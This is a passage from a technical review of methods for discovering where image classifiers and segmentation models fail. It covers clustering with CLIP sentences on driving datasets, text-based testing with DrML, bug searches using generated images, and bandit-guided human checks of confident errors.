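The NICO++ dataset is used to test models on familiar things in unfamiliar settings. Csurka and colleagues trained networks on six broad classes, each of which appeared mostly in one setting, and tested them on an even mix. In the version without labels, between 40% and 51% of PDiff's sentences per cluster named a true weakness, compared with 40% to 47% of FPDiff's and 20% to 29% of TopS's. The sentences included birds in water and vehicles among rocks, both rare in training. FPDiff also stayed ahead when the researchers raised the margin β so that only severe weaknesses counted. This evidence is firmer than the driving results because the dataset's own annotations determined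 which sentences fit which images. However, it concerns new combinations of class and setting, not unseen categories.

ImageNet was harder. The researchers examined three networks one class at a time, and the hardness ratio was only 0.13 to 0.24, even though they used labels this time to separate right predictions from wrong ones. TopS did best. CLIP has trouble with look-alikes, and even a correct sentence can be ambiguous. "An image of a water snake" could mean that the model fails to recognize water snakes or that it mistakes other snakes for them, and a developer needs the true class to know which.

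### Tunnels and rickshaws

Tunnels and rickshaws, two objects from the driving results, show that an unseen category may or may not be a failure region. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the Indian dataset's classes that Cityscapes lacks, so both are new to the tested model.

"Tunnel" is the method's clearest success on something the model had no label for. It belongs to S* on all three datasets. All four rules returned it on WildDash 2 and ACDC, and PDiff returned it on IDD.

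All four rules returned "rickshaw" on WildDash 2, and all but SetDiff returned it on IDD, but performance did not fall far enough on either dataset for it to count as a real weakness. By this measure it is a false alarm, even though rickshaws are unfamiliar to the model and do appear in the images.

Other objects fit the same pattern. "Guard-rail" names another class that Cityscapes lacks, and three rules returned it on ACDC, but it doesn't belong to S* on any dataset. "Animal on the road" belongs to S* on IDD but not on WildDash 2 or ACDC. Even on IDD, the animals may not be the only cause, because Varma and colleagues illustrate the category with a herd of buffaloes at dusk, and dusk is also a weakness.

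A tunnel changes the light across the whole scene, while a rickshaw affects only its own patch of road. In one WildDash 2 cluster, FPDiff returned "light reflection on the road" and "motion blur" for the tunnel pictures, both of which make cars and road markings harder to recognise. "Tunnel" may therefore describe a place where the model misidentifies familiar objects, more than an object that it can't identify.

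Rickshaws are also common in India. Suppose 60% of the pictures contain one, and the model scores 5 points lower on those pictures than on the rest. They then lower the overall average by 3 points, so the model's score on them is only 2 points below that average.

### Errors that a whole-image score misses

Whether rickshaws count as a weakness also depends on which pixels are scored. Csurka and colleagues don't specify how they treated pixels outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. De Jorge and colleagues, whose study comes partly from the same laboratory, ignored such pixels when they tested Cityscapes models on IDD and ACDC. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) also excludes them from evaluation. If Csurka and colleagues followed this usual practice, a model could label every rickshaw as a car or as road without lowering its score.

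Suppose a street picture contains ten known classes. The true and predicted car areas together cover 1,000 pixels and share 900 of them, so the overlap score for cars is 0.90. The model also labels a rickshaw of 500 pixels as a car. If those pixels count as errors, the car score falls to 900/1,500 = 0.60, and the mean over ten classes falls by 3 points. If the rickshaw is farther away and covers 100 pixels, the mean falls by 0.8 points. If the evaluation ignores the rickshaw's pixels, the score doesn't change, whatever the rickshaw's size.

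The errors can be serious. *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a network for which buses were a new class. The network labelled most trucks and trains correctly but split buses into segments of several classes. Varma and colleagues found that models trained on Cityscapes often label the flat ground beside Indian roads as road, even where driving on it may be unsafe. IDD has separate labels for such ground, so an evaluation limited to the Cityscapes classes could leave this error out too.

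A developer who wants to know whether a model fails on rickshaws therefore has to measure its performance on the rickshaws themselves. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) does this for unfamiliar objects by inserting them into Cityscapes pictures and measuring, pixel by pixel, how well a method separates them from the known classes. The LBEE scores instead measure whether pictures that contain an object have a lower overall score. If "rickshaw" fails that test, this is only weak evidence that the model handles rickshaws well.

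### Splitting by true performance

Entropy is a rough guide to which pictures are hard, so Csurka and colleagues repeated the ACDC experiment with splits based on labels. One split used *pixel accuracy*, the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. The other used mean intersection over union (mIoU), which gives each class equal weight.

| Rule | Hardness ratio: entropy | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | True positive rate: entropy | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
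|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopS | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| PDiff | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SetDiff | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the mIoU split, which uses the model's real performance, the contrasting rules named a true weakness two to three times as often in each cluster. Their coverage also rose, from 0.25 to 0.71 for SetDiff. But they found no more of the true weaknesses overall, and PDiff found fewer.

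More surprisingly, splitting the pictures by pixel accuracy, which also uses labels, worked about as well as splitting them by entropy, which uses none. One explanation is that large areas such as road and sky dominate pixel accuracy. Another is that mIoU also determines which sentences belong to S*, so the mIoU split has the advantage of sorting pictures by the same measure used to evaluate the result. The gain from the mIoU split probably overstates what better labels alone would achieve.

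Other evidence suggests treating the model's confidence on ACDC with caution. De Jorge and colleagues found that the average gap between a ConvNeXt network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points on Cityscapes, 5.3 on IDD and 20.1 on ACDC. The method only compares pictures with one another, so such a gap harms the split only if the model is more overconfident on some pictures than on others. Those pictures can then land in the easy set, which may be how some of the night pictures got there.

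### Changing the clusters and the sentence set

Csurka and colleagues measured very poor scores on IDD without clustering, partly because a single cluster yields only three sentences, which can cover at most 12% of the roughly 25 true weaknesses. The true positive rate rose for every rule as the number of clusters increased to 100, and PDiff gained most. This is partly because 100 clusters offer 300 places for only 148 sentences. The researchers judged 15 clusters a reasonable compromise. Keeping more sentences per cluster, up to ten, also raised the true positive rate and the Jaccard index, but the hardness ratio barely changed for most rules, and for FPDiff it was best with only one sentence per cluster.

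The choice of sentence set mattered even more. This table shows the range across the four rules on WildDash 2.

| Sentence set | Sentences | Hardness ratio | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset's class names | 74 | 0.10–0.27 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Handwritten | 148 | 0.40–0.71 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 1,016 | 0.40–0.78 | 0.04–0.08 |

With the class names, S* had just five entries: tunnel, bridge, traffic light, bus and snow. PDiff and SetDiff found all of them except "bus", and the other two rules missed both "bus" and "bridge". But PDiff's scores imply that its four correct answers were in a list of about 20. Many of the clusters were hard because of darkness or rain, which the class names don't describe.

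Three of those five entries, tunnels, bridges and snow, are not among the 19 classes the model can output. The other two, buses and traffic lights, are ordinary Cityscapes classes. At least 55 of the 74 class names are missing from the model's output classes, but only those three reduced performance enough to count, so a missing label was a poor predictor of a low score. However, some of the 55 names are parts or variants of familiar things, and the whole-image score may have hidden errors on the others.

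The long list from GPT-3.5 has the opposite problem. Its hardness ratios are as good as those of the handwritten list, so its descriptions were just as likely to be right. The true positive rate fell sharply because S* contained many near-copies of the same weakness, such as poetic phrases for night. If a fifth of the 1,016 sentences belonged to S*, even 45 perfect answers would reach a true positive rate of only 22%. A developer who had read "night" would hardly mind missing "miraculous midnight", so the true positive rate is misleading for lists with many synonyms.

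### Worse than which average?

S* compares the model's score in each condition with its average on the same dataset, and that average can already be low. De Jorge and colleagues report that one ConvNeXt network reaches an mIoU of 81.6% on Cityscapes, 65.7% on IDD and 60.6% on ACDC. Every ACDC picture was taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, so the model's score in fog may not fall below the ACDC average by the required margin, even if the model does much worse in fog than on a clear day. "Fog" and "rain" count as mistakes on ACDC in the table of scores, but a developer deciding where a car may drive would want to know about both.

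The margin of 0.2 standard deviations is also small for sentences that fit few pictures. If a sentence fits 25 pictures chosen at random, their average typically varies by 0.2 standard deviations, so the sentence would enter S* by chance about one time in six. Some of the "true" weaknesses may therefore be accidents, especially those based on few pictures.

### How reliable are the automatic judges?

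S* also requires deciding which of 148 sentences fit which of thousands of pictures, which would take people a very long time. Csurka and colleagues turned each sentence into a yes-or-no question and put it to two models that answer questions about images, OFA and LLaVA. They counted a sentence as fitting a picture only if both models answered yes. LLaVA builds on CLIP, so it might repeat the mistakes of the OpenCLIP model that selected the sentences. The researchers added OFA, which doesn't build on CLIP, to reduce that bias.

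They checked the judges against human annotations on WildDash 2, using the 74 class names.

| Judge | Agreement with people | True matches accepted | Non-matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 79.9% | 48.9% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA | 73.1% | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| Both must answer yes | 82.9% | 37.7% | 90.5% |

The pair agrees with people 82.9% of the time, but mostly by rejecting sentences that don't fit. It misses more than six in ten of the true matches. (LLaVA's agreement is higher than both of its other rates, which can't happen if all three come from the same pooled answers, so the figures are best read as approximate.)

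Errors like these can hide a real weakness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show a rickshaw, and the model averages 50 points on those and 60 on the rest. The overall average is 59.5, so the true gap is 9.5 points. At the rates above, the judges would accept about 19 of the rickshaw pictures and wrongly accept about 90 others. The average over these 109 pictures is 58.3, which shrinks the gap to 1.2 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is 3 points, so "rickshaw" would not enter S*. Such errors could explain the negative verdicts on rickshaws in WildDash 2 and IDD.

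On ACDC the error seems to go in the other direction, and PDiff gets credit for naming an object that probably isn't there. "Rickshaw" belongs to S* for this dataset, and the results credit PDiff with finding it in a cluster of rainy pictures. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC by driving around Switzerland, where a few rickshaws may operate for tourists, but it is much more likely that the judges mistook other vehicles for rickshaws. Such mistakes should be most common in dark or blurred pictures, where the segmentation model also does badly, so the pictures the judges accepted would have a low average score even without any rickshaws in them.

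Correcting this one entry would barely change PDiff's true positive rate, from about 10 out of 20 to 9 out of 19. It matters more that most of the other entries rely on the same judges, and few of those entries are as easy to check against geography. Both judges are several years old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Rickshaws in India don't require an automatic judge, because annotators have outlined the auto-rickshaws in IDD's 10,004 labelled pictures. A developer could compare the pictures with and without auto-rickshaws, and count how many of the outlined pixels the model labels as car, truck or road.

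## Can failures be found without any image of the unseen category?

Csurka and colleagues' search can reveal a weakness on rickshaws only if the unlabelled collection includes pictures of them. A developer without such pictures can still describe a rickshaw in a sentence or use an image generator to draw one. Both approaches have found real failures, mostly on familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. They are less reliable for rare objects, because the model that encodes the sentence or draws the picture may not have learned the object either.

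### Giving sentences to an image classifier

Zhang and colleagues developed DrML, a method for classifiers built on CLIP. A small classifier learns to predict the label from CLIP's embedding of each training picture. CLIP's embeddings of sentences have the same length, so the classifier can also label text. If it labels the sentence "a green triangle" as a square, it may well also label a picture of a green triangle as a square.

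The developer lists attributes, such as colours and sizes, and a program combines them into sentences. The program then ranks the combinations by the average probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Each combination is a candidate failure region that already has a description.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since CLIP places images and sentences in separate parts of the space. Let x be the embedding of an image, y the embedding of its caption and g = x − y the gap between them. A linear classifier multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, so

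$$Wx = W(y + g) = Wy + Wg$$

The outputs for the image and the caption are the same if Wg = 0. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. Images of triangles lie at (1, 1) and images of squares at (−1, 1), while their captions lie at (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The gap g is (0, 2) for both shapes, which is perpendicular to the direction that separates triangles from squares. A classifier with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 for triangles and −1 for squares, whether it receives images or captions. A classifier with weights (1, 2) and a constant of −2 gives the same outputs for the images, but it outputs −3 and −5 for the captions and so labels both "square".

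Training normally avoids the second solution because the second number is the same for every image, so a weight on it doesn't help separate the classes. Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights always ends up with Wg = 0 if the gap is exactly constant and at right angles to the data, and the image embeddings average zero in all other directions.

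Real embeddings roughly meet these conditions. In CLIP, the average gap for each object class in COCO, a set of captioned photographs, had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall average gap. For individual image-caption pairs, the similarity was only 0.70, which is a good reason to test many sentences per combination.

DrML can also remove the average gap directly. It subtracts the mean image embedding from every image and the mean text embedding from every sentence, which turns the example's embeddings into (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a classifier that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. Its F1 score, averaged over the objects, was 67.9 out of 100 on photographs and 54.3 on captions. Subtracting the means raised the caption score to 61.7 and barely changed the image score. (Some of the remaining difference may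 come from captions that don't mention every object.)

Subtracting the means aligns only the centres of the two groups. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that this subtraction improved the matching of images with captions but left the two groups with different distributions. The gap also varies by class. *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection* (2024) uses text to estimate how accurate different models will be on a new dataset, and adding a separate predicted gap for each class improved its estimates.

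### Orange triangles and green squares

Zhang and colleagues tested DrML on unseen data with 10,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles and squares in six colours, three sizes and four positions. They trained a classifier on about 1,300 of these pictures, all orange triangles or green squares. They then wrote sentences for all 36 combinations of colour, size and shape, and reworded each with 80 templates. The table compares the accuracy predicted from the sentences with the accuracy on pictures.

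| Combination | Predicted from sentences | Measured on pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The sentences correctly identified the two worst failures, where the classifier's reliance on colour gives the wrong answer. But they also predicted that the classifier would do little better than chance on pink and red triangles, which it almost always classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correct discovery because the training data contained none, but the classifier's accuracy on pictures shows this was a false alarm.

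One possible explanation is that pink and red look more like orange than like green, so a classifier that relies on colour would label pink and red squares "triangle". If so, these squares would be the real weakness, but the published results don't list them.

Across all the combinations, the correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.79, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.70. Using 20 generated pictures per combination instead of sentences lowered these correlations to 0.53 and 0.46. The generator, an early version of Stable Diffusion, sometimes drew the wrong shape, and for "red square" it drew Red Square in Moscow. On two datasets of real photographs, the correlations for sentences were 0.68 and 0.72.

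DrML also estimates how much each attribute affects a prediction, using a measure called the Shapley value:

$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \subseteq A \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\big(p_c(F \cup \{a\}) - p_c(F)\big)$$

Here A is the full set of attributes, F is a subset without attribute a, and p_c(F) is the average probability of class c for sentences with the attributes in F. The formula averages the effect of adding a over every order in which the attributes could be added. If "orange" raises the probability of "triangle" by 0.4 on its own and by 0.3 when the sentence already contains "small", its influence is 0.35.

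The measured influence on "triangle" was +0.37 for orange and −0.33 for green, which reveals the shortcut. For pink it was −0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the classifier's near-perfect accuracy on pictures of pink triangles.

The sentences can also serve as extra training data. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues trained on sentences about birds on the unusual background, which raised accuracy on water birds on land from 32.3% to 55.6%, and on land birds on water from 65.2% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the other two groups changed by less than 2 points. In a test on faces, where the training data contained very few Black people, accuracy on Black faces rose only from 90.0% to 90.8%. Zhang and colleagues say that this retraining can also fix errors on unseen data, but they give no such result for the coloured shapes. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*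 (2025) applies the same idea to descriptions written by a language model.

### Which classifiers accept sentences?

DrML works directly only on classifiers that use a shared image-text space, and most driving and medical models don't. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on photographs also works on pictures of written words, and vice versa. This transfer appeared in the deepest layers of CLIP but stayed near the baseline in DINO and MAE, which learn from images alone.

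*TextCAVs* (2024) gets around this with a simple linear layer that links the tested model's features to CLIP's. A sentence then corresponds to a direction v in the tested model's own feature space, and its effect on the score ℓ_k of class k is

$$S_k(v) = \nabla \ell_k \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇ℓ_k shows how the class score changes as the features change. A large positive value means that moving the features towards "stripes", for example, raises the score for "tiger". This measures the model's sensitivity to a concept, not its accuracy, so it can suggest a shortcut but can't show how often the shortcut causes errors. It will probably work poorly when the tested model lacks the relevant features, as with the network from Li and colleagues that couldn't tell dogs from cats.

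### Searching with generated pictures

Generated images work with any image classifier, and they need no labelling because the prompt already specifies the correct answer. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) combines the image generator Imagen with the captioning model Flamingo to search for failures of ImageNet classifiers.

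Imagen first draws many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Flamingo describes the ones that the classifier gets wrong, for example by noting that the fly is on a yellow flower. Imagen then draws new pictures from that description z, and the description counts as a failure if it makes errors more likely for the true class y:

$$P(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y) > P(f(x) \neq y \mid y)$$

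Finally, the program tests each sentence of the description separately and drops adjectives to find a short version that still causes errors. The table lists three results for a ResNet-50.

| Object | Added description | Wrong label | Plain prompt | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
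| Crayfish | It is in a net | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of computation. The plain prompt for Persian cats alone required 9.1 million pictures. Generated pictures also tend to be easy to classify. The classifier made serious errors on 0.48% of the plain generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set, so the rates in the table probably understate the problem.

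The search can also miss worse failures. It missed Persian cats in snow, which Wiles and colleagues thought to test themselves. The classifier labelled these cats snow leopards five times as often as it did the cats on green backgrounds.

### Testing combinations systematically

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of attributes instead of captions. For minivans, varying the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background gave 18,720 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* reduced this number by choosing prompts so that every combination of values for any small set of attributes appears at least once.

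For example, two colours, two backgrounds and two viewpoints make eight combinations, but these four prompts contain every possible pair of values:

| Colour | Background | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Snow | Rear |
| Orange | City | Front |
| White | Snow | Front |
| White | City | Rear |

Metzen and colleagues covered every combination of three attributes with 1,230 prompts and 16 pictures per prompt. They ranked the prompts by the median probability of each wrong label, so one or two badly drawn pictures would have little effect on the ranking.

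One of the worst prompts for "snowplow" described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, but changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture didn't cause this error. Snowplows are often orange and often appear in snow, and a rear view doesn't show whether there is a plow on the front.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) reduces the number of pictures much further. With k attributes of two values each, it can use as few as 2^(k−p) pictures instead of 2^k, where a larger p means a smaller design. Seven attributes make 128 combinations, but eight pictures can be enough to estimate the effect of each attribute. The method then calculates how much of the variation in the model's loss comes from each one. Such a small design cannot separate the effect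 of one attribute from the joint effects of others, so it could give a misleading explanation of the snowplow error, which depends on at least three attributes together.

*HiBug2* (2025) also predicts failure regions that are missing from the available data. In the worst case, accuracy on the predicted regions fell by 64.6%.

These tests mostly put a known class in an unusual setting. To test a new subtype, a developer could ask the generator for pictures of a Dalmatian and count "dog" as the correct answer. Metzen and colleagues ran a similar test when they planted errors in a CLIP-based classifier of cars and trucks. Each error affected one combination of car type, colour and background, such as a red van in a forest. With 16 or more pictures for each of the 100 combinations, their method ranked the planted errors at or near the top. For a new class, generated pictures could show which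 wrong label the model tends to choose.

### Do the failures occur in real photographs?

Wiles and colleagues first checked their results with 30 photographs from Google Image Search for each of four queries. Adding a flower to the query for flies raised the number labelled as bees from zero to two, and adding a net to the query for crayfish raised the number labelled as chain-link fences from zero to four.

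A larger check was less encouraging, as only six of 36 other failures found with generated pictures also appeared in photographs. The check tested five ResNet-50 networks on up to 100 downloaded photographs for each prompt. In the clearest case, the networks labelled robins as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time in photographs from searches for flying robins, compared with 1.1% in those from searches for robins in general. For the other 30 failures, the networks never chose the predicted wrong label.

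Wiles and colleagues think the samples were too small. That is plausible for failures that affected about 1% of the generated pictures, but not for every failure. The classifier labelled 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, so 100 matching photographs should have produced dozens of errors. Either the search results didn't match the description, or the generated pictures didn't look like real envelopes.

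Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for photographs of small orange minivans in snowy forests, and removed poor matches by hand. The networks each classified between 6 and 8 of the remaining 16 photographs as snowplows. One network, ConvNeXt-B, made this error on 6 of the photographs but only 1% of the generated pictures, so testing on generated pictures had revealed a real weakness but badly underestimated it for that network.

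Some apparent failures are the generator's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, about twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers as bees. Generators can also over-represent unusual examples. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with roughly 1 in 10,000 in nature. Running several classifiers on the same pictures helps, because a picture that at least one of them labels correctly probably shows the right object.

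The artificial look of generated pictures seems to be a smaller problem. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compared plain generated pictures of ImageNet classes with versions whose content was changed to make them harder. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the plain pictures and fell only on the harder ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, concludes that simulated scenes can reproduce many trends from real-world tests. Generated pictures are therefore a reasonable way to find suspected weaknesses, but measuring how serious those weaknesses are still requires photographs.

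### When the helper model hasn't learned the object

Both approaches assume that CLIP or the image generator has learned the category that the tested model lacks. That assumption is safe for Dalmatians, which are common on the web, but riskier for rare animals or specialised vehicles.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much the number of training examples matters. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both the image and the caption in large web datasets, then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

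$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

If b is 10 percentage points, raising accuracy on a concept from 30% to 50% takes 100 times as many examples. The pattern remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-duplicates don't explain it.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues collected photographs of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Part of the gap may also arise because similar species are hard to tell apart, however common they are.

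A second helper model may not solve the problem, because concepts that are rare in one web dataset tend to be rare in others. The correlation in concept frequency between the web datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

Newer studies find the same pattern. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reproduced the straight-line trend on ImageNet classes. It also showed that a model trained with rare concepts repeated more often did better on them than an ordinary model trained on twice as many samples. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL were worse at recognising emotions with rarer names, such as contempt. That study measured rarity by counting words in books, not in the models' training data, so its evidence is less direct.

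Testing a classifier on generated images can give wrong results if the generator hasn't learned the object. Udandarao and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models generated the wrong thing when asked for a chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird. If the picture shows some other kind of object, a classifier that labels that object correctly appears to fail. A classifier may also appear to succeed when it can't recognise the real species, because the picture shows a more familiar bird.

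Newer generators reduce this risk. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) identified ten classes that Stable Diffusion 2 drew poorly but Stable Diffusion 3 drew well. Repeating an old test with a current generator could reveal failures that the original test missed.

Adding a detailed description to compensate for an object's unfamiliar name can make CLIP-style encoders less accurate. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two pretrained models on bird species. Both were most accurate when given the species name alone, and adding a description like one in a field guide to a short prompt lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 84.8% in one model and from 55.9% to 50.1% in the other.

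### Sentences that CLIP cannot tell apart

CLIP can fail to encode how the objects in a sentence relate, even when it has learned every one of them. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system for finding such errors without images or labels. It looks for pairs of sentences, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", that have nearly the same CLIP embedding but different meanings according to a separate language model. Because the two sentences should produce different outputs, at least one of the embeddings must be wrong.

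GPT-4 then looked at 150 of these pairs at a time and described what they had in common. Over several runs, it found 14 types of failure, including negation, quantities and the positions of objects. To test the descriptions, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs for each type. For 12 of the 14 types, at least half of the new pairs also had nearly identical embeddings. When GPT-4 wasn't shown the original pairs, it named only two of the types, so it wasn't just repeating known problems.

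The errors carried over to image generators. Five widely used systems drew at least one incorrect picture for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline set.

Because of this, DrML can miss some failures, and retraining the classifier can't fix the problem. If two sentences have the same embedding, the classifier must give them the same output, even if it treats the corresponding photographs very differently. A text test could miss the failures of a driving model that recognises one cyclist but not a group, or one that overlooks people only when they are behind a car. When Tong and colleagues asked for sentence pairs relevant to self-driving cars, an average of 87.5% had nearly identical embeddings.

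The 14 types mostly concern relations and details, so they are a smaller problem for tests that only name an object. A developer can check for them in advance by comparing the embeddings of the test sentences. Tong and colleagues found that when two sentences' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.88, image generators tended to produce pictures that people couldn't tell apart.

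## How can a few human checks expose confident errors?

A search that starts from low-confidence images misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. A person can spot such an error by looking at the image, but most confident predictions are right. If 1% of them are wrong, a person checking at random will find about one error per 100 images. Lakkaraju and colleagues improve on random checking by using each answer to decide what to check next.

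The method searches one predicted class at a time. For "cat", it takes every image that the model labels "cat" with a confidence above a set cutoff. A person then says what a selected image really shows. If it shows a white dog, the label is an error. The same is true of a rabbit, even if "rabbit" isn't one of the model's classes. The method can therefore find errors on both new subtypes and new classes.

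### Dividing confident predictions into groups

The first stage groups images with similar features and similar confidence, since the model probably treats them alike. Each candidate group has a pattern, which is a short list of conditions that its images meet. A standard data-mining algorithm lists the patterns that occur often. The method then looks for a set of patterns P that covers every image at the lowest total weight:

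$$\min_{P} \sum_{q \in P} g(q), \qquad g = \lambda_1 g_1 - \lambda_2 g_2 + \lambda_3 g_3 - \lambda_4 g_4 + \lambda_5 g_5$$

For each pattern q, g₁ adds up the distances of the group's image features from their average, and g₂ adds up their distances from the averages of the other candidate groups. The terms g₃ and g₄ do the same for confidence, and g₅ counts the conditions in the pattern. The λs set how much each term matters. A group has a low weight if it is compact, different from the others and described by few conditions.

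Finding the best set is a version of the *weighted set cover* problem, which has no known fast exact solution. The method therefore works greedily, repeatedly picking the pattern that covers the most uncovered images per unit of weight. For example, it picks a pattern that covers 12 new images at a weight of 4 over one that covers 20 at a weight of 10. If all the weights are positive, the total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of images. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about seven for 1,000 images.

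For photographs, the features record which small patches of colour and texture an image contains. Each group is therefore described by a few patches that a person has to interpret, rather than by a sentence. Even so, the patterns gathered the errors into fewer groups than did k-means, a common clustering algorithm.

### Choosing the next image

The second stage is a *multi-armed bandit* algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine, and each check is a play. A check of image x earns

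$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the label is wrong}] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

In the image experiment every check cost 1 and γ was 0.2, so an error earned 0.8 and a correct prediction earned −0.2. The algorithm checks one image from each group, then keeps choosing the group with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here ū_i is the average reward from group i, n_i is the number of checks in that group, and n is the total over all groups. The second term favours groups with few checks, whose averages are still uncertain.

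Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a machine's payout stays the same, but each check removes an image from its group. Suppose a group of ten images contains five errors, and the first five checks find them all. After three more checks, the plain average still gives an error rate of 62.5%, although neither of the two remaining images is an error. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore multiply each old result by a discount:

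$$\theta_j = \frac{\text{images left in the group now}}{\text{images left just after check } j}$$

With these weights, the estimated error rate drops to 41%. The sum of the discounts also replaces the plain count n_i. In a general-purpose discounted bandit, someone has to choose how quickly old results lose weight, but here the discount follows from the group's size.

The following invented run has three groups of images that a model confidently labels "cat". Group A contains 4 white dogs, group B contains 30 white cats, and group C contains 14 brown dogs and 6 brown cats. The scores shown are the ones the algorithm compares before each check, excluding those of empty groups.

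| Check | Score A | Score B | Score C | Group checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | A | Error |
| 2 | – | – | – | B | Correct |
| 3 | – | – | – | C | Error |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | A (tie) | Error |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.41 | 2.41 | C | Error |
| 6 | 2.15 | 1.55 | 2.05 | A | Error |
| 7 | 2.11 | 1.57 | 2.07 | A | Error |
| 8 | empty | 1.27 | 1.85 | C | Correct |
| 9 | empty | 1.44 | 1.42 | B | Correct |
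| 10 | empty | 1.06 | 1.50 | C | Error |

Ten checks find seven errors, compared with an average of 3.3 for ten random checks. The algorithm returns to the white cats at check 9 because it has checked only one of them and has just found a correct prediction in the brown group.

The real image experiment followed a similar course. The algorithm could request checks on a fifth of the confident "cat" predictions. It often chose white chihuahuas until none were left, kept returning to brown dogs, and chose white cats less often. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured *regret*, the gap between a strategy's reward and the reward from always choosing the best group. Their algorithm had lower regret than checking images at random or checking the least confident ones first. It also beat two strategies that picked the images least like the training data, which the algorithm could not access. However, the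 main image result is for a decision tree, a much simpler model than a modern vision network.

### When the errors don't cluster

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that confident errors are more common in some groups than in others. If every group had the same share of errors, finding an error would not help predict where others are, and the bandit would do no better than choosing groups at random.

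The other assumption is that the available features are enough to separate the failing images from the rest. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, examine cases where they aren't. Their example is a clinic without a CT scanner, whose records list lung cancer patients as having asthma or pneumonia. More checking doesn't help if the checker has only the same records. They argue that the problem is then intractable without an unrealistically good judge, and that the solution is to collect new features, such as scans.

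With photographs, a person can usually see details that the features don't capture, so the checks still reveal individual errors. But if the features don't encode coat pattern, Dalmatians will be scattered among many groups, and finding an error on one won't help find errors on the others. The tested model's own embeddings are a risky choice because the model may never have learned to distinguish coat patterns. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so a developer can group the images with another network's features instead.

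### Finding the same blind spot again and again

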